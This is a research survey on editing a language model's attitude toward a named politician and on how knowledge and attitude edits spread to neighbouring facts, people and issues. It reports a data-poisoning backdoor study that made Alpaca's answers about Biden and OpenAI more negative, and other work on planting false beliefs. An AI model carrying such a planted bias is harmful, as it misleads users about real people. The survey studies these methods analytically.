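A developer can also fine-tune the model on questions about the senator, paired with answers that show the desired evaluation. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers, and the model has to generalise from them. If the attitude is unwarranted, the answers should treat the senator the same as colleagues with similar records, and the training set should include those colleagues. Otherwise the model may learn to praise all senators. A developer can instead train the model on invented documents that describe the desired behaviour.

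This method can use full written answers, so it doesn't have to reduce an attitude to one word or one direction. Its main disadvantage is that the only way to specify what should stay the same is to add more examples.

The best-known evidence that training can change an attitude toward a named person comes from a security study. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, measured how far altered training data could shift a small chatbot, Alpaca 7B. With 1% of the data altered, the share of negative answers rose sharply for each target. They also tested nine related topics per target, with 200 questions on each, and the closest ones barely moved:

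| Target | Negative answers, before and after | Two most similar topics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | Kamala Harris 0% → 1.5%; Donald Trump 35.5% → 36.0% |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | DeepMind 6.2% → 11.5%; SpaceX 2.0% → 3.5% |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | Euthanasia 7.3% → 10.2%; gun control 5.2% → 4.7% |

The change for Harris is about three answers in 200, which could be chance. DeepMind's rise of 5.3 percentage points is the largest for any related topic, and no other exceeded 3 points. Yan and colleagues note that more similar topics tended to move slightly more.

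They suggest that the model's attitude toward abortion was the hardest to shift because people have argued about abortion for so long that the model had already absorbed a great deal of text about it before this training. OpenAI was a newer subject with less text to override. If they are right, a model's attitude toward a long-serving president should be harder to edit than its attitude toward a new senator.

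Other figures from the same experiments weaken this explanation. When the altered data was favourable, positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%. This was a larger shift than for either of the other targets, which could not rise much because they were already above 80%. A stronger reference model, explicitly told to be negative, gave negative answers 44.0% of the time for Biden, 76.5% for OpenAI and 34.0% for abortion, close to Alpaca's results in each case. The questions may therefore be part of the limit. Yan and colleagues point out that a request for Biden's key achievements is hard to answer negatively.

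The training also made answers about Biden worse. GPT-4 rated them 5.3 out of 10 on average, down from 7.3, though answers to general questions hardly changed. The attitude was hard to suppress with a prompt. Asking Alpaca to avoid bias had almost no effect. Asking GPT-3.5 to do so reduced its negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the 0.5% from a version trained without the altered data.

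Adding balanced data worked better. When 0.5% of the training data was altered, adding ordinary answers about Biden equal to 1% of the data reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. This suggests that a developer can dilute an unwanted attitude with a modest number of fair examples, although Yan and colleagues mixed both kinds of data from the start and didn't try to repair a finished model.

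Alpaca is far weaker than current assistants, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Training can still give larger models specific preferences, as Sheshadri and colleagues showed by planting behaviours in them.

### Access, durability and precision

| Method | Access needed | Durability | Precision for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | The weights | Stays in that copy of the model, though later training may alter it | Good for facts in some models; little evidence for attitudes |
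| Steering | The activations, every time the model runs | Ends when someone switches it off; a new model needs a new vector | Depends on the rule for when to steer |
| Outside memory or prompt | Only what goes in and comes out | Ends when someone removes it; can move to a new model | Depends on how well a classifier recognises relevant questions |
| Training on examples | The weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | Stays in the weights, though later training may alter it | Little effect on most related topics in Alpaca; depends on the examples |

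The best method also depends on where the attitude comes from. If the model stores a verdict on the senator, a weight edit at the senator's name is suitable. If the model infers the verdict from the senator's record, correcting a false belief about the record would be more direct. If the attitude is part of the assistant's character, an instruction or further training is more likely to change it.

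A developer who doesn't know which of these applies could start with an instruction that a classifier adds when the senator comes up, because removing it restores the original model exactly. The instruction hides the attitude without removing it, though, so the attitude could still show wherever the classifier fails to recognise the senator, for example in a summary that refers to the senator's bill only by number.

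## How far edits to facts spread

An edit to one fact can fail to update facts that depend on it, change facts that should stay the same, or do both. Suppose a developer changes the team that a model names as Lionel Messi's. The model should then also name a different league, and perhaps a different country of residence. These are entailed changes, meaning changes that should follow from the edit. Messi's birthplace and other players' teams should stay the same, and any change to them is spillover. Ripple effects are all the changes an edit makes beyond its target, including both entailed changes and spillover.

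### A new sibling for Prince

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that tests for both failures. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria then check the model's other answers:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
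|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe |
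| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same answer as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test for spillover. The other four criteria test for entailed changes.

The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Averaged over the six criteria, three methods that rewrite weights (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) scored between 38% and 66%. They did well on subject aliasing, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting, but worse on most other criteria. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, logical generalisation reached 26.5%, each kind of composition about 38%, and relation specificity 37.6%. The edit about Prince usually also held when he was called by his full name, but it usually didn't change the facts that follow from it, and it often damaged other facts about him.

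Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, this method scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME.

Edits to famous subjects produced fewer of the changes they entailed. ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation in GPT-J when the subjects were chosen at random, but 5.5% when they were popular. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject. The model kept its original answer in at most 32% of the failures they analysed. In the rest it declined to answer, gave a different wrong answer or wrote unrelated text.

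Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken effect, so methods with different success rates were scored on different sets of edits, and their averages are not strictly comparable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used the same rule, and the number of edits that qualified ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. Averaging the criteria also hides the difference between the two failures. An edit that changed nothing beyond its target would score 100% on preservation and relation specificity and 0% on the other four criteria, for an average of 33%.

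### Newer models, same gap

Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of putting the new fact in the prompt. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits:

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| No edit | 0.07 | 0.15 |

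In Qwen, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. But 100 edits is a small sample, and results for GPT-J conflict. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that a plain "Imagine that" prompt scored 26.1% in GPT-J, against 48.4% for ROME. With added worked examples that break a question into steps, the prompt scored 47.5% in GPT-J and 89.8% in the more capable Vicuna 7B. The advantage of prompting therefore seems to depend on how well the model can reason from a fact it has just read.

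*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gave real offices and companies fictional new leaders, whom the model couldn't already know about. After being edited with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-32B recalled 96.5% of the new facts but correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions that needed a new fact as an intermediate step.

Gao and colleagues instead trained the model on questions of this kind, such as one about the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling, the fictional new head of McDonald's. They gave a copy of the model a background story about the appointment and had it answer the questions. They then trained the model to match those answers, usually without giving it the story. This raised the score from 4.3% to 93.8%.

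Most of that gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions, which already reached 86.5%. The multi-step questions helped more when an answer required two or three new facts (71.9%, against 36.5% for ordinary fine-tuning). They also reduced spillover onto neighbouring facts. On a second set of edits, which replaced true facts with false ones, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model every new fact, but the model then answered only 52.7% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, compared with 83.3% when the multi-step questions were used.

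Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and asked about safety procedures in commercial bakeries without mentioning the temperature. Edits made with AlphaEdit mostly did not affect the answers to such questions. A persuasive prompt did, and so did training on 40,000 invented documents. But the training needed a tag at the start of each document and an equal amount of ordinary web text. Without them, the model too readily mentioned the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.

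Spillover also remains common with methods designed to limit it. After a series of edits to Mistral 7B, *FisherEdit* (2026) scored 51.1% on the RippleEdits test of facts that should stay the same, compared with 45.7% for AlphaEdit. It scored less than a point lower on the edits themselves, but about half of the facts that should have stayed the same still failed the test.

### Predicting spread from gradients

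It would be useful to know before an edit which facts it will disturb. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. A gradient lists how much the probability of an answer would change if each weight in the model moved slightly. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts:

GradSim = cos(∇*P*(*a*₁ | *q*₁), ∇*P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂))

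Here *q* is a question, *a* is the model's answer to it before the edit, and ∇ stands for the gradient. The reasoning behind the measure is easiest to see for a small training step of size *η* that raises the probability of the first answer:

change in *P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂) ≈ *η* ∇*P*(*a*₁ | *q*₁) · ∇*P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂)

The second probability rises with the first if both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, but hardly changes if they depend on different weights, because the product is then near zero. This is only a rough guide for ROME, which solves for a change to one matrix instead of taking such a step.

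Qin and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, GradSim predicted how well an edit carried over to the facts it entailed, with correlations as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation between GradSim and preservation or relation specificity, which measure whether facts that should stay the same do.

An edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria shows how little the spread of an edit depends on logic. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the sentence and its negation have very similar gradients. The models also tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. In a bilingual model, an edit made in Chinese or English often didn't carry over to the other language, where gradient similarity (GradSim) was close to zero.

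### Predicting spread from activations

Computing gradients for thousands of facts takes a lot of memory, because each gradient is as large as the model. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare activations instead. Their measure, CLaRE, runs the model on each fact's prompt and takes the activation *h* at the last token of the subject, in one layer about a third of the way through the model:

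CLaRE = cos(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*h*₁ · *h*₂) / (length of *h*₁ × length of *h*₂)

The layer is the last one that causal tracing associates with facts (layer 9 in Llama 3 8B, for example). Calculating the score doesn't require editing the model.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B) they drew 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a fact to edit and a control fact to leave alone. They made the edits with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how much the model's response to the control fact changed in two ways:

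- logit shift = length of (logits before − logits after)
- probability shift = |log *P*(original answer) after − log *P*(original answer) before|

Control facts with higher similarity scores also tended to change more. The rank correlation between score and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE's correlation was higher with every model, editing method and measure of change.

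These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do in practice. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of logit shifts, and correlations tend to be higher in a sample that deliberately includes both extremes. Most randomly chosen pairs have similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, where little happens after an edit, and noticeable changes began at about 0.7. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper also gives lower correlations for the logit shift in Llama 3 (0.62–0.71 instead of 0.80–0.88), even though it is supposed to use the same pairs and the same layer.

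A high score means a change is more likely, but not certain. The capitals of Denmark and Sweden have a similarity of 0.88 in GPT-2 XL, but editing the model to make London the capital of Denmark barely changed the probability of "Stockholm" (a shift of 0.07). Some of the paper's other exceptions are less convincing. Baser and colleagues describe a shift of 2.12 as minimal, but if the shift is in natural logarithms, the probability changed by a factor of more than eight.

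The main limitation for work on attitudes is that both measures of change ignore direction. Suppose an edit about another person raises the probability that a model calls a senator honest from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability shift is ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if the probability had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. CLaRE might identify which people an edit will affect, but these results can't show whether the model's attitude toward them would improve or worsen.

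GradSim could in principle do this, because the product of two gradients has a sign. A researcher could replace the probability of an answer with the valence *s* of the model's rating, and calculate

cos(∇*s*(senator), ∇*s*(colleague))

A positive value would predict that training the model to rate the senator higher also raises its rating of the colleague, while a negative value would predict a lower rating. This method is only a proposal, and GradSim's weaker results in these experiments suggest that its predictions would be rough.

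### The same person, or merely nearby

Spillover can affect other facts about the same person, or facts about someone else whom the model represents similarly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, call the first a ripple effect in the same entity and the second a ripple effect in hidden space. They argue that the first is a special case of the second, because an edit damages other facts about a person when those facts share parameters with the edited fact, not because they concern the same person.

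The distinction still matters for testing, because a researcher can list the other facts about a senator but can't learn from a biography who is close to the senator inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the best existing editing method severely affected 16.51% of facts unrelated to the edit. They found the facts that had changed most and retrained the model on them, which reduced the overall effect by about 55%.

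Some of this damage probably has little to do with closeness. Wang and colleagues made 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. It rose by 981 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and by 995 for facts with no chain of similarity to them, so ROME seems to have damaged the model as a whole. After 50 MEMIT edits, perplexity for these groups rose or fell by about 1.

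The CLaRE results suggest that famous people are risky subjects for an edit. The five facts in GPT-J with the most close neighbours are all about film actors. Kate Winslet's citizenship has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, and Audrey Hepburn's birthplace with 1,222. One group of closely connected facts covers 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its connections are between different subjects. The senators most exposed to an edit of one senator might therefore not be that senator's closest allies.

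When prompts begin with a person's name, as a test of stored attitudes requires, researchers can use CLaRE to compare people but not different facts about one person. The activation at "Hepburn" is identical for prompts about Hepburn's birthplace, profession and reputation, so CLaRE gives every pair of these facts a score of 1.

### Planning the neighbourhood in advance

A developer can also decide before the edit which facts should change and which should not. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues first measured how often existing methods get this wrong. In GPT-J, five methods made an average of 62.5% of the changes that should have followed from the edit and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit made more of the right changes than average (66.8%)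 but also disturbed more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2%), so improving on one measure doesn't guarantee improving on the other.

Their own method, joint neighbourhood optimization, builds two lists for each edit. If the edit changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump, logical rules add a change of First Lady to the first list. The second list contains facts to preserve, such as the country's capital and currency. As in ROME, each fact has a key *k* and a value *v* in one layer with weights *W*. The method searches for all the new values together, by minimising

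loss = Σ −log *p*(new answer *i*) + *α* Σ (1 + *d*ᵢ) ‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖² + *β* Σ *s*ᵢⱼ ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖²

The sums cover the edit and the facts on the first list, and ‖ ‖² is a squared length. The first term makes the model give the new answers. The second penalizes moving each value from its present position, and *d*ᵢ increases the penalty for facts whose keys point in nearly the same direction as a key on the second list. If the closest key on that list has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 1.8 times what it would be with no overlap. The third term keeps the values of related facts close together when their keys are close, because a single matrix can't easily map similar keys to very different values. The weight *s*ᵢⱼ is roughly 1 divided by the squared distance between the keys. *α* and *β* set the balance between the terms.

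Before changing any weights, the method checks whether the planned values would produce the right answers, and refuses the edit if too many would fail. It then makes the change with AlphaEdit's formula. On 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, with refused edits counted in the scores, it compared with AlphaEdit as follows:

| Measure | AlphaEdit | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 99.2% | 96.2% |
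| Logical generalisation | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Both kinds of composition | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Subject aliasing | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 41.4% | 63.8% |

Removing the second term lowered relation specificity by 16 points and preservation by 19. Removing the third lowered each of the three measures of entailed change by about 11 points. This suggests that each term has the separate effect Huang and colleagues designed it to have.

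The method uses logical rules to derive the consequences of an edit and writes them in alongside it, so the improvement doesn't show that the model infers them itself. Huang and colleagues didn't use the benchmark's questions to build the lists, but the rules cover the same kinds of relation that the benchmark tests. They acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee the right result for facts that aren't on it.

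### What carries over to attitudes

When an edit changes a fact, logical rules determine what else should change. If Carminowe is now Prince's sibling, then Prince must also be Carminowe's sibling. But if an edit makes a model view a senator more favourably, logic requires almost no change in its view of anyone else. The model has no logical reason to change its view of the senator's spouse, party or main bill.

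An edit to an attitude still has a few entailments. The new attitude should apply to the same person under another name or a description, such as "the junior senator from Ohio". These cases correspond to subject aliasing and the second kind of composition. Comparisons should also agree with the ratings, so a model that now rates the senator above a judge shouldn't still say that the judge is the better person. If the edit works by correcting the senator's record, the correction may have further consequences. For example, if another official took the bribe, the model's view of that official should get worse.

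Judging people consistently can require changes that an edit doesn't logically imply. Suppose an edit makes a model more forgiving of a senator who missed many votes. If the model also becomes more forgiving of colleagues who missed as many, a developer who wants it to judge everyone by the same criteria would welcome the change, while one who only wanted to remove a groundless dislike of that senator would count it as spillover.

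The spillover tests are easier to apply to attitudes. An edit meant to change how honest a model rates a senator should not change its assessment of the senator's competence or its answers about the senator's birthplace and voting record. The DiCaprio failures also suggest easy checks for whether an edit toward "admirable" makes the model complete "The senator is not" with "admirable" or answer unrelated questions about the senator with that word. Models already evaluate some politicians differently in different languages, so an edit made in English could leave the old attitude in place in Russian.

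A researcher could use CLaRE to rank other politicians by how similar the model's representations at their names are to its representation at the senator's name, then check the ratings of the closest ones, with some distant ones as controls. The threshold of 0.7 comes from facts and might not hold for attitudes. Researchers would still have to measure directly whether warmth toward one politician spreads to other politicians or political issues.

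Joint optimization would be simpler in one respect, because the list of things to change would contain little more than the senator's other names and descriptions, all with the same target. The list of things to preserve would be harder to write. It should clearly include birthplaces and voting records, but it should include the model's present view of a colleague with a similar record only if the developer has decided that view is warranted.

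## How far a change of attitude spreads to other people, topics and claims

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on attributed opinions, the views a model's answers ascribe to a person. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each edit reversed one public figure's attributed position on one issue, for example by making the model describe Kamala Harris as an opponent of higher taxes on the wealthy. The researchers then asked the edited models about Harris's other positions, such as her view of LGBTQ rights, and about other people's positions on the same issue, such as John Kerry's view of those taxes. The edit should leave these answers unchanged, so any change in them is spillover.

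The positions came from OnTheIssues, a website that summarises where American public figures stand, based on their speeches, votes and decisions. Cao and colleagues kept only the positions that the models already reported correctly in a multiple-choice test, which left 2,178 positions held by 261 figures. They tested eight editing methods and made one edit at a time.

### What one edit did to its neighbours

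GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 2:

| Score | The answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | gives a different opinion, attributes no opinion to the person, or is unreadable |
| 1 | gives the right opinion, but with no evidence, unsourced evidence or contradictory evidence |
| 2 | gives the right opinion and sourced evidence that supports it |

For the edited opinion, "right" means the new, false one. For neighbouring opinions it means the original one, so a high score there means that the edit left them alone. The main results were as follows, with Llama's score first and Mistral's second:

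| Method | Edited opinion | Same figure, other issues | Other figures, same issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.73 / 1.42 | 1.74 / 1.46 |
| ROME | 0.99 / 1.30 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 1.14 |
| LoRA | 1.00 / 1.09 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Steering (range of three methods) | 0.25–0.54 / 0.08–0.25 | 0.45–1.26 / 0.99–1.43 | 0.29–1.09 / 0.78–1.37 |

A single ROME edit lowered the score for the same figure's other opinions nearly to zero in both models. It lowered the score for other figures' opinions on the same issue less, especially in Mistral. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, lowered both scores nearly to zero.

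Steering mostly failed to produce the new opinion, but it could still disrupt existing ones. The worst case was ActAdd in Llama, which scored only 0.26 on the edited opinion and lowered the two neighbouring scores to 0.45 and 0.29. Cao and colleagues suggest that one pair of statements, the true opinion and the false one, is not enough to find a reliable direction. Braun's experiments, in which a stable vector usually required about 150 pairs, support this.

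### What a low score means

The score measures both whether the model still gives the original opinion and whether it supports that opinion with evidence. An edit that only taught the model to answer in one sentence, without evidence, would lower every score of 2 to 1 but change no opinion.

The averages still set limits on how many opinions survived. If the average score is *s*, the share of answers that gave the original opinion is at least *s*/2 (if they all scored 2) and at most *s* (if they all scored 1), or 100% when *s* is above 1. After a ROME edit, this gives:

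| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same figure, other issues | 4–8% | 4–7% |
| Other figures, same issue | 38–75% | 57–100% |

Mistral's score for other figures could therefore have fallen without any change of opinion. One result suggests that much of the fall came from a lack of evidence in the answers. When Cao and colleagues added a request for evidence to the questions, the edited models' scores for other figures rose from 0.75 to 0.98 for Llama and from 1.14 to 1.59 for Mistral. Mistral's new score was higher than the unedited model's score without the request.

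The same explanation doesn't account for the results for the edited figure. Even with the request for evidence, the scores for that figure's other opinions reached only 0.18 and 0.13, so the model did not give the original opinion at least 82% of the time.

It is unclear what the model wrote in those cases. A score of 0 covers a reversed opinion, a claim that the person has no opinion, and gibberish. A model would score 0 if it now described Harris as conservative on every issue, or if it answered every question about her with the same sentence about taxes. Cao and colleagues describe the damage as overfitting, which fits the second case better. Sorting the zeros into reversed, missing and unreadable answers would show which case occurred. It would be evidence of a coherent shift if the reversed answers all matched the other party's positions.

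This damage is unsurprising if the key came from the name alone, as it normally does in ROME. The edited layer would then return the same new value whether a question about Harris goes on to mention taxes or guns, and later layers would have to limit its effect to taxes. Kerry's name produces a different key, which would explain why the damage to other figures was smaller. For the same reason, an edit that makes a model rate a senator as more honest could also change its answers about the senator's competence or birthplace.

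The other main limit is that these are opinions the model attributes to people. A model could wrongly report that Harris opposes a tax and still rate Harris exactly as before. Cao and colleagues have released their code and data, so a researcher could repeat the edits and ask the model to rate Harris before and after each one. Under the computation hypothesis, the rating might change, because the model would be judging Harris by different positions. A stored verdict should not change unless the edit damages it directly.

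### Claims that support the judgment

An edit can also spread too little. After a ROME edit, Mistral wrote that Harris supports an "absolute right to gun ownership", then called this misleading and credited her with a bill to ban assault weapons. Llama tended to give no evidence.

Multiple-choice questions show the same gap. The edited Llama picked the new opinion 94.5% of the time when it had to answer with a single letter. When it had to analyse the evidence first, it picked the new opinion and gave a supporting analysis 33.0% of the time. For Mistral, the rates were 86.0% and 46.4%. Challenging the model had less effect. When the question emphasized the person's real position, the score for the new opinion fell from 1.30 to 0.98 in Mistral and from 0.99 to 0.91 in Llama.

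Cao and colleagues also developed an improved method. Its edits come with matching evidence and do less damage to neighbouring opinions, but most of the same figure's other opinions still fail the test.

An edit that changes an attitude but leaves the supporting facts the same isn't always faulty. A developer who removes a model's groundless dislike of a senator wants the facts to stay the same, and the model should then be able to use them to defend its new evaluation. If it keeps listing reasons for the old evaluation, either the edit changed only the wording of the verdict or the old evaluation was not groundless.

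### Other judgments of the same person

Making a model represent someone as more honest may also make it represent them as kinder or more competent, because its scales for such qualities overlap. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested this on 360 words, such as "army" and "city", in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They built 32 scales, including beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences in activations within ten pairs of opposites.

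They then pushed each word along one scale and asked the model to place it on another. They changed the activations only where the word itself appeared, so the push could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the word. The geometry gives a simple prediction. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the directions of two scales, each one unit long, then

movement along *u*₂ = size of the push along *u*₁ × (*u*₁ · *u*₂)

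If the directions for "honest" and "competent" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a model's representation of a senator one unit toward "honest" also moves it 0.3 units toward "competent". Similarly, a push along one scale changed the models' answers on another scale more when the two scales were more closely aligned.

The 32 scales overlapped considerably. Three directions captured more than 45% of the variation among them in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the scales were unrelated. The direction that captured the most variation corresponded closely to good versus bad. An edit that strengthens almost any favourable trait could therefore make the model's general evaluation more favourable too.

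The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were weaker too. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore think the large model is harder to steer in general, rather than that its scales are more separate.

A change made in the weights also spreads. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, altered the numbers that represent a word before the first layer of three Gemma 3 models. In their example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. For the most closely aligned pairs of scales, the average side effect was about 10 percentage points in the smallest model.

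A developer could try to avoid this by removing the overlap between scales. When Kozlowski and colleagues tested a transformation that does roughly that, the positions of words on the scales matched human ratings about 20% less well. Some of the overlap is apparently part of what the words mean. If people generally expect honest politicians to be kind as well, an edit that completely separated honesty from kindness would make the model's representation of honesty differ from theirs.

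Neither of these studies reports results for politicians, and Kozlowski and colleagues dropped the liberal–conservative scale because the human ratings of it varied too much. The spread between traits is well supported for ordinary words, but it is still unclear whether it is as large for a senator, about whom a model stores hundreds of specific facts.

### GPT-4o on Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) shifted GPT-4o's attitude toward Vladimir Putin without changing its weights, by having it write essays about him. It wrote 50 favourable essays, 50 unfavourable ones, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. After each essay, they told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should rely on its broad knowledge. The model then rated Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic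 effectiveness and his vision.

GPT-4o's combined rating of Putin averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after it wrote a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and 1.03 below the mean after an unfavourable one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 900 chats, the gap between the favourable and unfavourable conditions was 1.76 standard deviations if they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay. It was 2.32 if they told the model it could choose but hinted at which essay would help them more. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that, in raw points, the gap under this apparent choice was 1.5 on leadership and 2 on Putin's effect on Russia.

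Lehr and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just done. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) offer the simpler explanation that any text about Putin earlier in the conversation affects what the model writes later. When they put the essays in the user's message, so that the model hadn't written them, the ratings still shifted in the same direction. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data invalidate this objection.

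Cummins and colleagues have the better explanation of the basic shift, and Lehr and colleagues had suggested that context might account for part of it. But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, which didn't vary the model's apparent choice, so their results can't explain why apparent choice made the shift larger. The size of the effect matters more than this dispute for the question of spread. An essay of about 600 words moved the model's rating of a very famous person by one or two points out of seven, and the shift presumably vanishes in a new chat.

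The experiment contains a hint of spread between judgments of the same person. Lehr and colleagues report a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.84 for the four questions in the first study. For four questions with an average correlation of *r*,

alpha = 4*r* / (1 + 3*r*)

so 0.84 implies that *r* is about 0.57. The ratings of Putin's leadership, economic record and vision therefore tended to rise and fall together. This isn't good evidence of spread, though, because an essay in praise of Putin may well have covered all of them. An essay restricted to his economic record, followed by questions about his honesty, would be a better test.

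The control essay, on the normal distribution, is neutral, so the comparison can't show whether the praise had to be about Putin. Warm praise of a national park might also have raised the ratings somewhat.

### Associates and rivals

Very few studies test whether changing a model's attitude toward one person also changes its attitude toward others. Lehr and colleagues repeated their experiment with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, but they don't report asking GPT-4o to rate Xi after an essay about Putin. The closest result is from Yan and colleagues, who found that training Alpaca against Joe Biden hardly changed its answers about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

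Two findings give reason to expect more spread than that. Models give similar sentiment labels to politicians with similar politics, and CLaRE's results suggest that edits spread to other people whom the model represents similarly. But similar ratings don't have to depend on each other, so changing one may not change the other.

The Putin experiment would be easy to extend. After a favourable essay about Putin, the researcher would ask for ratings of several other people, and the pattern would show what kind of spread, if any, had taken place:

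| Person rated | The text's warm tone spreads | The attitude spreads by association | No spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | Up | Up | Up |
| An ally, such as Sergei Lavrov | Up | Up | Same |
| An opponent, such as Volodymyr Zelensky | Up | Down | Same |
| A chemist with no link to Russia | Up | Same | Same |

The opponent is the most informative case. A general increase in warmth would raise ratings of both Putin and Lavrov, as would an attitude spreading through political ties, so a study that tested only allies could mistake the general increase for spread through those ties. The researcher should also discard essays that mention the other people, since the model might be repeating what it had written about them.

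The same four ratings would work after an edit to the weights or with a steering vector.

### From one politician to a party

No published experiment seems to have changed a model's attitude toward one politician and then tested its attitude toward the rest of the politician's party.

A test should average over many politicians, because a small change that is lost in the noise for one person can be clear for a group. Suppose an edit makes a model warmer toward one Republican senator. The researcher leaves that senator out and calculates

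spread to the party = average change for other Republicans − average change for Democrats

If other Republicans rise by 0.10 and Democrats by 0.02, the spread to the party is 0.08, and the 0.02 is probably a general rise in warmth. With 25 politicians from each party and changes that vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10²/25 + 0.10²/25) ≈ 0.06

so a spread of 0.08 would be distinguishable from zero. A spread of 0.03 would need about four times as many politicians.

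A positive result could still have two causes. The edit may have pushed the model's representation of the senator along a direction that all Republicans share, or it may have changed how the model writes about politics in general. The second is more likely after fine-tuning, especially if the training examples read like campaign literature.

### Issues and causes

There is also no direct test of whether coldness toward a senator makes a model colder toward the senator's main bill. Cao and colleagues' results for "the same issue" concern what other people think about it, and the study did not measure the model's own view of the tax.

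Research on party politics gives some reason to expect that changing a model's attitude on one issue will affect its attitude on others. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on answers that mostly Democrats preferred and another on answers that mostly Republicans preferred. They left all questions about one policy area out of training, then tested the models on that area, and repeated this for each area with five training runs. The two versions of Qwen still diverged on the questions left out of training, but the effects in other model families were weaker and less consistent. The researchers conclude that training can create broader political associations, but that the result isn't a coherent ideological shift.

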